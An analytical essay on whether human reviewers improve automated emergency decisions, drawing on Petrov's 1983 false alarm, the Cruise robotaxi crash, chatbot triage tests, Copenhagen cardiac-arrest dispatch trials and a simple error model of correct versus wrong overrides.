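The remote staff's response shows that recognising an emergency is of little use if nobody acts on it. One of them recalled seeing the woman "flung onto hood" and hearing the bump, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. By then the taxi was moving. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Cruise classed the crash as minor 20 minutes afterwards, and the first known internal message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning.

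Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for a remote operator before moving and that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. Both claims seem right. Cruise chose a software fix for its 950 systems and said the update would have kept the taxi where it was.

### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov's job was to pass a judgement up the chain of command, and he reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

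Petrov gave several reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew that the system was new and distrusted it, and the ground radars had not confirmed anything. His reasoning about the number of missiles can be written as

odds of attack over fault = prior odds × P(five launches reported | attack) / P(five launches reported | fault).

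The satellites could detect what looked like a launch, but Petrov had to judge how likely an attacker was to send only five missiles. He relied on his knowledge of nuclear strategy, which was not part of the system's input. Programmers could have added a rule to treat small attacks as suspect, but an enemy who learned of it could have exploited it by sending only a few missiles.

Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but he told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain. He also thought it lucky that he was on shift, because he had a civilian education and his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders. If he was right about them, the safeguard depended on who was on duty, and another officer might have passed the warning on as real. Even then, war might not have followed, because his superiors could also have looked for confirmation from radar before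 acting.

### Emergencies that a chatbot sent home

Older systems failed on unusual cases partly because they accepted little information. A language model accepts almost anything a person can type, so far fewer cases should fall outside its design. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The model had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

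The result that drew the most attention was that the model under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure is 33 of 64 responses, which came from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the model under-triaged none. The 52% figure suggests that the model had trouble with conditions that are dangerous because of how they are likely to progress, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model misses emergencies in general.

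These failures do not fit any of the four sources very well. Asthma is an ordinary emergency, and the decisive facts were often in the prompt. In one explanation the model showed bad judgement by identifying raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounting it because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such patients, which is plausible for the asthma, but they didn't test any clinicians on the same prompts. The ketoacidosis case had blood values close to the usual diagnostic threshold, so some doctors might hesitate over it too, although the three physicians who set the correct answers largely agreed.

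In another part of the test, a 27-year-old man said that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, and a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description, the banner appeared in none. Blood tests have no bearing on whether somebody is suicidal, so a person reading the message would be unlikely to make this mistake. In borderline cases, the model's recommendation also shifted 13% of the time when the patient's friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% of the time otherwise. Dispatchers can make a similar mistake when they follow the caller's own account of the problem.

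A smaller comparison had better results. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave ten case descriptions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the NHS 111 online symptom checker, which takes patients through fixed questions. Both language models recommended hospital for all five emergencies. NHS 111 recommended only a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. Both models also recommended hospital for a kidney infection that a general practitioner could have treated.

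Brown wrote the descriptions, set the correct answers and tested each system once. When a system suggested several options, she counted the most urgent, which helped Gemini, because it had also offered a less urgent route for an ectopic pregnancy. Five successes also prove little. If a system has caught all of *n* independent cases, the highest miss rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

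1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which for five cases is 45%. The two tests conflict less than their headlines suggest, since Brown's emergencies included a stroke and other conditions with well-known warning signs, and ChatGPT Health also did well on emergencies of that kind.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so neither test gives a current miss rate. Research on emergency calls is further behind. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found only two that used a language model as the main system. One asked GPT-4o Mini, already an old model, to choose which of several ambulance requests should come first. The model agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous, so many of its apparent errors were in cases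 where the paramedics disagreed.

### What the Copenhagen software missed

Real calls are a better test than written descriptions. In *When the machine is wrong* (Nikolaj Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), trained auditors reviewed the calls that Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software got wrong. In 31% of the arrests the software missed, the caller had described a completely different condition. In 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier.

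A service probably needs people for some of these cases. A dispatcher who hears that a patient is breathing normally can ask the caller to describe each breath, and one who shares a language with the caller can switch to it. But inaccurate descriptions mislead dispatchers too, and language barriers also hinder them. *Help seeking and barriers to emergency care* examined 17 calls about 13 cardiac arrests in Copenhagen housing areas where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities. Dispatchers recognised arrests late or missed them in calls that involved language barriers, very distressed callers or several people talking at once.

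In 13% of the false alarms, the patient already showed irreversible signs of death. The software was in a sense correct, because the heart had stopped, but an alert is meant to start a resuscitation that might work. A dispatcher who hears that the body is cold and stiff will usually understand at once that resuscitation cannot work.

Lee and colleagues rate the error analysis as having a high risk of bias. The percentages also cover only missed calls, so they don't show how unusual these features were. If callers reported normal breathing in a similar share of the arrests that the software caught, the 28% would mean little. It would be more useful to know how many of the missed arrests the dispatchers recognised.

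### Remembered rescues and forgotten mistakes

One objection to the second premise is that people tell stories about overrides that prevented disaster and forget the ones that were wrong. Petrov became the subject of films, but an officer who wrongly dismissed a minor alarm would get little attention. Hindsight adds to this bias, because Petrov's reasoning from the same evidence would look like negligence if the five missiles had been real.

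Famous rescues and blunders show that people sometimes catch what machines miss, but not how often. Remembering the famous rescues makes human judgement look more reliable than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a wrong override that causes a disaster gets an official inquiry, while a dispatcher who quietly catches a problem usually leaves no record. It isn't obvious which bias is larger.

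Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a stronger objection in an essay on military targeting for West Point's Modern War Institute. In the essay's example, soldiers are looking for a white van that may carry explosives, and defenders of human control say that only a person on the spot can read the context. Santoro answers that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect a single operator under stress to do better. He proposes that people set the balance between missed threats and wrongful attacks in advance, then watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

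Three Mile Island supports Santoro's argument, since the operators there did worse than the automatic pumps. But his argument concerns an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and the most convincing rescues don't meet that condition. Petrov knew something about nuclear strategy, and a driver would have felt the bump. Engineers could in principle build a cue into a model, but that doesn't help the patient if they haven't yet done it.

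Recognising that something is wrong can be much easier than knowing what to do about it. A driver in the Cruise taxi would only have had to keep her foot on the brake. Recognising the problem helps when doing nothing is safe, as it was for the stationary car. It helps much less with a failing reactor or an approaching earthquake, where stopping the system is itself dangerous, and Santoro's doubts about the stressed operator apply more strongly in those cases.

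The objection that seems most likely to grow stronger is that there are fewer and fewer cases machines can't handle. Cruise changed its software after one crash, and the USGS is changing how ShakeAlert processes false readings. Language models can already interpret many calls that a keyword system could not. A person who is useful today because she can make sense of an odd remark may not have that advantage in a few years.

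Each of those fixes came after the failure, and a good record beforehand offered limited reassurance. By the formula above, 170 alerts without a false one are still compatible with a false-alert rate of nearly 2%, and according to Luu's notes, the Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. New systems also fail in ways nobody had thought to look for, such as a crisis banner that disappears when the blood tests are normal. The premise is weaker than it was and will probably weaken further, but the remaining cases are the ones designers find hardest to list. Whether a system can flag such cases itself is a separate problem.

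### How to count recognitions fairly

The fairest comparison has operators and software judge the same cases independently, then checks both against what happened. The study of 851 cardiac arrests summarised in the European resuscitation guidelines comes close. Only the dispatchers recognised 38 of the arrests (about 4.5%), which is the nearest thing to a count of emergency calls where a person recognises what software misses. Only the software recognised another 52, but if the two were equally good at recognising arrests, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

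A cardiac arrest registry records only cardiac arrests, so it would not show that a dispatcher had realised a family was breathing carbon monoxide. A study that scores dispatchers only on the question the software was built to answer will tend to miss the cases in which they noticed that it was the wrong question. To find these cases, researchers would need to follow up a random sample of all calls, regardless of how the software classified them, and establish what each caller needed.

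They would also need to record false alarms, because an operator who treats every odd call as an emergency will recognise every disguised emergency. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, software classified 60.8% of cases correctly and call-centre specialists 47.6%, but the software under-triaged slightly more cases (8.1% against 6.7%).

Services could log every override with its time, the operator's reason and the outcome, along with the cases in which operators accepted the machine's answer. Cases the system was not designed for are so rare that the log would collect them slowly. Researchers could therefore add staged calls, with actors making some calls that disguise an emergency and some harmless ones that sound just as odd. Somebody other than the operators should choose these calls in advance, because choosing afterwards from the cases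 people caught would make human recognition look perfect. Each staged call should also go to many operators, since Petrov's own account suggests that the result can depend on who is on shift.

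## When adding a human reduces total error

An operator who reviews a machine's decisions will correct some of its errors and wrongly change some of its correct decisions. The third premise was that both come from the same freedom to judge, so limiting one limits the other. A model with five numbers is enough to test that premise and work out when the reviewer does more good than harm.

### Corrections against wrong overrides

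Suppose a machine decides whether each case is an emergency, and a reviewer checks every decision and can reverse it. A share *u* of the cases fall outside what the machine was designed for, and we assume for simplicity that it gets all of those wrong. Its error rate on the rest is *e*. The reviewer corrects a fraction *c*₁ of the machine's errors on cases it was designed for and *c*₂ of its errors on the others. She also wrongly overrides a fraction *w* of its correct decisions.

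Alone, the machine has an error rate of *u* + (1 − *u*) × *e*. The reviewer's corrections are subtractions from that rate and her wrong overrides are additions to it, so she reduces total error when

(1 − *u*) × *e* × *c*₁ + *u* × *c*₂ > (1 − *u*) × (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Since the decision is yes or no, reversing a wrong one always makes it right. The condition therefore means that more than half of her overrides must be correct.

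If *u* = 0.5%, *e* = 2%, *c*₁ = 0.3 and *c*₂ = 0.6, then in 100,000 cases the machine makes 97,510 correct decisions and 2,490 errors, 500 of them out-of-design. The reviewer corrects 897 errors, of which 597 are ordinary and 300 are out-of-design. Review therefore reduces total error only if she wrongly reverses fewer than 897 of the correct decisions, which means *w* must be below about 0.92%. Total errors fall to about 2,080 if she reverses one correct decision in 200, but rise to about 3,540 if she reverses one in 50. It would be hard to tell which of these rates a reviewer had from a single shift of 100 calls.

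### Why a better machine needs a more restrained reviewer

Now suppose engineers cut *e* to 0.2%. The reviewer still rescues 300 out-of-design cases, but she corrects only about 60 ordinary errors and could spoil 99,301 correct decisions. The limit on *w* drops to about 0.36%. A reviewer with a *w* of 0.5% used to remove a net 409 or so errors per 100,000 cases. With the better machine she adds a net 137 or so, even though her own performance hasn't changed.

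Most cardiac arrest alerts are false for the same reason. The reviewer is in effect detecting machine errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. With the weaker machine, correct decisions outnumber errors by 39 to 1, so she has to be at least 39 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. With the better machine, she has to be at least 142 times as likely. Even if *e* fell to zero, the out-of-design cases would keep the limit at about 0.30%. With *e* at 0.2% and those cases ten times rarer, the limit would be about 0.09%.

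Reviewers differ in how readily they override the system. A reviewer who acts on slight suspicions will usually correct more of the system's errors but also override more of its correct decisions.

| Reviewer | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *w* | Change in errors per 100,000, *e* = 2% | Change in errors per 100,000, *e* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to override | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2% | +555 | +1,487 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5% | −409 | +137 |
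| Reluctant | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1% | −301 | −121 |

The moderate reviewer is the best partner for the weaker machine, and the reluctant reviewer is the best partner for the better machine. But the reluctant reviewer's restraint means rescuing 200 of the 500 out-of-design cases, 100 fewer than the moderate reviewer. The third premise is right to that extent, but it holds only while *c*₁, *c*₂ and *w* rise and fall together. Better information could lower *w* without lowering *c*₂.

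In practice, experts seem to override formulas too often. Psychologists call the typical good override a "broken leg" case. For example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg, so she should predict better than the formula. Yet Dawes and colleagues, quoted in CogSci Summaries, concluded that "when operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", and that relying on the formula alone is more accurate overall.

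Evidence from dispatch points the same way but is weaker. A Danish audit, *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, covers almost 200,000 calls and links 13 of 18 potentially preventable deaths to dispatchers not following the protocol. In a Norwegian study that the audit cites, call-takers followed their protocol in 75% of calls. If Danish dispatchers followed theirs about as often, departures from protocol were much more common in the calls that ended in these deaths than in calls generally. But some of the departures may have been oversights rather than deliberate overrides, and an audit that starts from deaths misses any patients saved by a departure.

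The model also assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert as the machine improves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical case studies and describes a "dominance trap", in which people correct an algorithm less when it is much stronger. That would lower *c*₁ and *c*₂, and therefore the limit on *w*.

### When a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm

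So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that a missed emergency is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. If a reviewer sends help where the machine would not, she reduces the total weighted error when *k* times the number of emergencies she catches exceeds the number of false alarms she adds. If she cancels the machine's responses, the number of false alarms she removes must exceed *k* times the number of emergencies she wrongly cancels.

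In the earlier example of an imaginary call centre with 10,000 calls and 100 cardiac arrests, the software flagged 90 arrests and 495 other calls and missed ten arrests. If one missed arrest counts as much as 20 false alarms (*k* = 20), a reviewer who sends help to five of the ten missed patients can also send 100 needless ambulances without doing more harm than good. That is an error rate of about 1.1% on the 9,405 ordinary calls that the software had classified correctly. If the two errors counted equally, she could send only five needless ambulances.

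A human who cancels 396 of the 495 false alarms breaks even if she also cancels about 20 of the 90 real arrests. If a missed arrest and a false alarm counted equally, she could cancel all 90 real arrests and still come out ahead, so raw error count is a poor way to judge an emergency service.

Services rarely state their own *k*. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* reports 78% over-triage, meaning a stronger response than the patient needed, and 4.6% under-triage. For trauma care in the field, the American College of Surgeons' Committee on Trauma accepts 30–50% over-triage but only 5–10% under-triage. Medical dispatch has no agreed equivalent. The trauma ranges don't give an exact weight for either error, but they show that doctors tolerate far more over-triage than under-triage.

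### The cost of waiting

If the system can't act until a human has reviewed the case, every patient waits, including those whose cases it classified correctly. The average harm per case from this delay is roughly the share of cases that are real emergencies, multiplied by the length of the review and the harm of each minute's delay. Review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

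The moderate reviewer working with the weaker machine removes about 409 errors per 100,000 cases. Suppose that 10,000 of those cases are cardiac arrests and that a patient whose arrest is missed has no chance of survival. If each minute's delay reduces the chance of survival by 3–6%, as the European guidelines estimate, a half-minute review would do as much harm as 150 to 300 missed arrests, and a full-minute review could cancel the gain. With the better machine, the reluctant reviewer removes 121 errors, so even her review would do more harm than it prevents if it took half a minute.

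A faster review would do less harm, but it would give the reviewer less time to notice anything, so *c*₁ and *c*₂ would probably fall.

### Acting on either judgement or on both

In the model, the reviewer always makes the final decision. A service could instead collect the human and machine judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule, acting if either reports an emergency or only if both do. The table below applies the accuracy figures from Copenhagen to 100,000 calls, 657 of them cardiac arrests, on the assumption that the software and the dispatchers err independently.

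| Rule | Missed arrests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 99 | 2,583 |
| Dispatchers alone | 148 | 397 |
| Act if either says so | 22 | 2,970 |
| Act only if both say so | 224 | 10 |

Under the either-or rule, an arrest goes unanswered only if the human and the system both miss it, so their miss rates multiply, while their false alarm rates nearly add. Under the both-agree rule, the false alarm rates multiply and the miss rates nearly add. The both-agree rule makes the fewest total errors, 234 against 2,992 for the either-or rule, but it misses a third of the arrests. The either-or rule is better once a missed arrest is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

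Campagner and colleagues call these rules diagnostic alertness and diagnostic skepticism. They point out that skepticism can improve accuracy when a condition is rare, because it cuts false alarms, and that alertness can improve accuracy when the condition is common. Cardiac arrest is rare among emergency calls, so accuracy alone would favour skepticism. Alertness is justified only because missing an arrest does more harm than a false alarm.

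Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for chemical plants face this choice between sensors. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) works through an example.

| Shutdown happens when | Chance of failing when needed | False shutdowns, compared with one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor demands it | 3.3% | 1 |
| Either of two demands it | 0.14% | 2 |
| Both of two demand it | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
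| Any two of three demand it | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

The usual compromise is to act when two out of three sensors agree. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a system that acts when *k* of its *n* sensors agree can tolerate *n* − *k* sensors that fail to respond and *k* − 1 that raise a false alarm. These tolerances always add up to *n* − 1, so a service with one human and one machine must choose between tolerating a missed emergency by one of them and tolerating a false alarm by one of them. Adding a third judge, such as a second dispatcher, would let it tolerate one of each, but only if the service can spare the person and the time.

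False activations of a safety system can be dangerous as well as expensive. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates needlessly while somebody is driving. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) warns that operators lose trust in, and may bypass, a system that causes needless shutdowns, and that each restart is another opportunity for human error. IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false activations.

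### Errors that human and machine share

The reduction in false shutdowns that Kenexis reports depends on the sensors failing independently. Its figures match Ye's formula with a 72-hour repair time and no shared failures, but the full formula also includes a term for causes that affect every sensor at once. If 5% of false trips had such a cause, requiring two sensors to agree would make false shutdowns about 20 times rarer instead of 1,550 times rarer.

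Dispatchers and software listen to the same caller, so their errors are likely to overlap too. In the extreme case, the software would miss only arrests that the dispatchers also missed, and the dispatchers would raise false alarms only on calls that the software also flagged. The either-or rule would then give the same results as the software alone, and the both-agree rule the same results as the dispatchers alone, so combining them would have no benefit.

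In the study of 851 cardiac arrests in the European guidelines, dispatchers and software disagreed about only 90, which gives a rough idea of how much their misses overlap. Two independent listeners would disagree that rarely if each recognised about 94 or 95% of arrests. That is close to the top of the range reported for dispatchers, so many of the misses were probably shared.

People may not account for this overlap when they weigh a machine's prediction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Two readings of the same scan rest partly on the same evidence, so their agreement should be less reassuring than agreement between separate tests.

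The published model most similar to the one here is from breast cancer screening. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a reader who examines X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious features. It splits cancers into easy and difficult cases and uses invented but realistic miss rates.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
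|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary use | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the software succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the software fails | 18% | 90% |

Together, the reader and software miss 18.9% of the cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer reduces that only to 18.7%, because readers catch most easy cancers without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are only a tenth of the total, reduces it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, the pair would miss 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss a feature that the software has correctly marked.

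For an emergency service, a machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help the person working with it. Software that recognised cardiac arrests when callers say the patient is breathing would probably help dispatchers more than software that got slightly better at recognising obvious arrests. Strigini and colleagues also warn that readers may change their behaviour when the software changes, and the old miss rates used in their method would then no longer apply.

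### Alarms tuned for the machine alone

The voting rules treat the operator as another sensor, but she usually sees the machine's alarm before she decides. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement with signal detection theory, which describes an observer by her ability to tell a signal from noise and by her threshold, the amount of evidence she needs before reporting a signal. The three reviewers in the earlier table could be the same person with three different thresholds.

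In Sorkin and Woods's model, an automatic monitor and a human watch noisy, partly correlated channels, and the human investigates after an alarm. Designers normally set the alarm threshold to give the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the human and machine together, whose performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's strategy and workload. They expected large gains from setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

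Changing the alarm threshold changes *e* and, because the operator reacts to the change, also *c*₁, *c*₂ and *w*. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gives one reason for this reaction, which is that people tend to disregard an imperfect aid even when its advice would help them. A threshold that catches a few more emergencies but raises many more false alarms could therefore lead the operator and alarm together to catch fewer emergencies.

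### Teams against their better member

Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together mostly show that when the machine is more accurate than the person, wrong overrides add more error than correct ones remove. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23.

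The average combines opposite results. The combination beat both the human and the AI by 0.46 when the human alone was better than the AI, but when the AI alone was better, adding the human made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's.

Two tasks from one of the experiments, both using an AI that was right 73% of the time, show the difference. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Together they made 17 fewer errors per 100 photographs than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That is four more errors per 100 reviews than the AI made alone, so people must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are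 also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits both results.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022–23, but a larger update suggests that the problem persists with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. In the 171 results that included the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. Human audits of the agents' work were small, but the result agrees with that of the earlier review, which people compiled by hand.

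It is less certain how far this applies to emergencies. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, so the result is mainly about approval and is weak evidence about a person who steps in only occasionally. Laboratory tasks also include few of the disasters that might lead a service to keep an operator. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human who prevents rare but very harmful errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average. In the model, if an out-of-design error did ten times as much harm as any other, the moderate reviewer's 300 rescues would count as 3,000, and she would be well worth adding to the better machine.

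That defence requires people to be good at unusual cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which human-AI teams did not beat the AI alone on three difficult tasks when the examples were unlike the AI's training data, where a person ought to be most useful. Unfamiliar examples of a familiar task are not quite out-of-design cases, since the AI could still represent them and give a correct answer. Still, the result is a reason to measure *c*₂ rather than assume it is high.

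Averages across people can also hide opposing effects. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer help. The computer had no significant effect on average, but it helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones.

### Overriding the obvious errors

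To keep the benefits of both, the reviewer would have to override the machine almost only when it is wrong. Her confidence alone is not enough to identify those cases. Suppose she is 95% sure of her answer on each of 100 calls and is right on 95 of them, so her confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the machine disagrees with her only on the five calls she has wrong, every override she makes will be a mistake.

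*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules for turning calibrated probabilities from several parties into a yes-or-no decision. Calibrated means that of all the cases given a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. The paper proves that any such rule will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The result applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whoever is more confident.

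A service can get around the theorem in two ways. One is to learn how the human and the machine perform on the same cases, and so where each does better. A service could do this for common types of call, but it would wait a long time for enough out-of-design ones. The other is to let one party decide by default and the other override only when certain. This suits broken-leg cases well. A dispatcher who learns that the patient has signed a refusal of resuscitation has a decisive fact that the defibrillator lacks, but one who merely finds an alert implausible may be wrong to override it. A service could let the first dispatcher override at once and require the second to get another opinion if there was time.

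Requiring operators to be certain before they override would prevent many wrong overrides and still permit some rescues, but it would also let some wrong overrides through and block some rescues. The officer in Hawaii believed the missile was real, so the requirement would not have stopped him. It would have stopped Petrov, who said he had never been certain.

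## Human approval of what the system advises

In an approval design, the software only advises, and nothing happens without a dispatcher's consent. This is attractive because it limits the harm bad software can do, but it also limits the benefit of accurate software, since advice helps a patient only if somebody acts on it.

Two randomised trials have tested this design on real emergency calls, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden. They were the only randomised trials among the 18 studies in Lee and colleagues' review of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch. Eleven of the other studies built a model and tested it on past data, but none tested it on independent data from elsewhere. The review left out preprints and conference papers, where a lot of AI research appears, so it may have missed some trials.

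### The Copenhagen trial

Over 16 months from September 2018, Copenhagen's software flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of them entered the trial. A random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, but *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that under the protocol they were first supposed to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing.

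Blomberg and colleagues describe the trial as double-masked, although a dispatcher could see whether there was an alert on her screen. In the control group, the software recorded alerts but did not display them. A dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had withheld one, had found nothing suspicious or was down, so she had no reason to treat control calls differently from ordinary calls. The evaluators who timed dispatchers' decisions from the recordings also did not know which group a call was in.

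After randomisation, the researchers excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls, leaving 654 confirmed arrests. Of the excluded calls, 4,283 were false alerts, meaning that the Danish cardiac arrest registry had no matching arrest. The rest included repeat calls about the same patient and calls where somebody had already started resuscitation.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
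| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Delay from alert to recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The differences in recognition and in CPR instructions were not statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the software did not show the alert, they took about 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared, so the alert seems to have sped up recognition very little on average.

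The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have gained only 9.5 points. (They recognised 77.5% of arrests across all calls, but the trial included only those that the software had flagged, which tend to be easier for dispatchers too.) By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. Dispatchers who saw alerts missed 22 arrests, compared with about 30 expected at the control group's rate. The alerts may have prevented about a quarter of the expected misses, but chance could also explain the difference.

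Excluding the false alerts was reasonable for measuring recognition, since a dispatcher can't recognise an arrest that isn't happening. But it removed 82% of the randomised calls, including nearly all the calls where an alert could do harm. The trial therefore doesn't show whether dispatchers who saw false alerts sent more needless ambulances, or whether the extra questions delayed help for patients with other emergencies. The same dispatchers also handled both groups, so if they learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better, the control group would have improved as well, which masking could not prevent.

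### What automatic obedience would have done

Acting on every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more full responses, about 28 for each additional arrest. Dispatchers missed these 54 arrests in the trial, 22 with the alert on the screen and 32 with it hidden. Over the 16 months, that works out to roughly three more full responses a day and one more recognised arrest every nine days.

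On calls where following the alert would have changed the response, the alert was right about 54 times and wrong 1,519 times, so a dispatcher who disagreed with it was right about 97% of the time. Following the alert despite this makes sense only if missing a cardiac arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a needless full response.

The policy may well lose more lives than it saves. Suppose, as an invented figure, that recognising an arrest during the call raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. Saving one life would then take 20 more recognised arrests and about 560 needless responses. If more than one in 560 of those responses fatally delayed help for somebody else, the policy would do net harm.

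The extra dispatches would mostly harm different people from those they help. A cardiac arrest registry would record the benefit to a patient whose arrest the dispatcher would have missed. But if someone else dies after waiting ten minutes for an ambulance, that death is hard to trace to a false alert across town. Crews and other road users also face some risk from the extra driving under lights and sirens. The 2.7% increase in ambulance dispatches may understate the strain, because Copenhagen also sends a physician's vehicle to each suspected arrest and presumably has far fewer of these vehicles than ambulances.

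*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* considers a similar trade-off in England. It concludes that adding more trigger terms to the dispatch protocol would produce more false positives and harm the ambulance service's overall performance. It recommends that call handlers follow the existing protocol more closely instead.

The obedience estimate is also a count of recognised arrests, not of survivors. Dispatchers in the trial recognised 92% of the arrests but gave CPR instructions in only 63%, so some of the 54 patients would probably have gone without compressions even if the dispatcher had believed the alert.

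### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the MADLAD trial, which ran in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland. The software was meant to help dispatchers choose who should get an ambulance when one became free and two or more patients were waiting with needs that a nurse had classed as low priority.

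The program used the patient's age and sex, the answers given during the call and the nurse's notes to predict four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport under lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and admission to hospital or death. It weighted the predictions 4:2:1:1 and added them into one risk score.

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button, which randomly assigned the situation to one of the two groups. In the group with advice, the screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the program was confident and orange if it was not. The dispatcher then discussed the patients with the nurses who had taken the calls, and decided who would get the ambulance.

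Spangler and colleagues judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score, which measures how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. A choice was correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who had the highest score when the crew arrived, and ties counted as correct. The trial included 1,245 situations.

| Who chose | Right patient first |
|---|---|
| Chance | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without advice | 62.5% |
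| Dispatchers with advice | 68.3% |
| The program, if dispatchers had always followed it | 72.2% |

Dispatchers beat chance by about seven points without advice and by about 13 with it. They also seem to have decided faster with advice. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 seconds without, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

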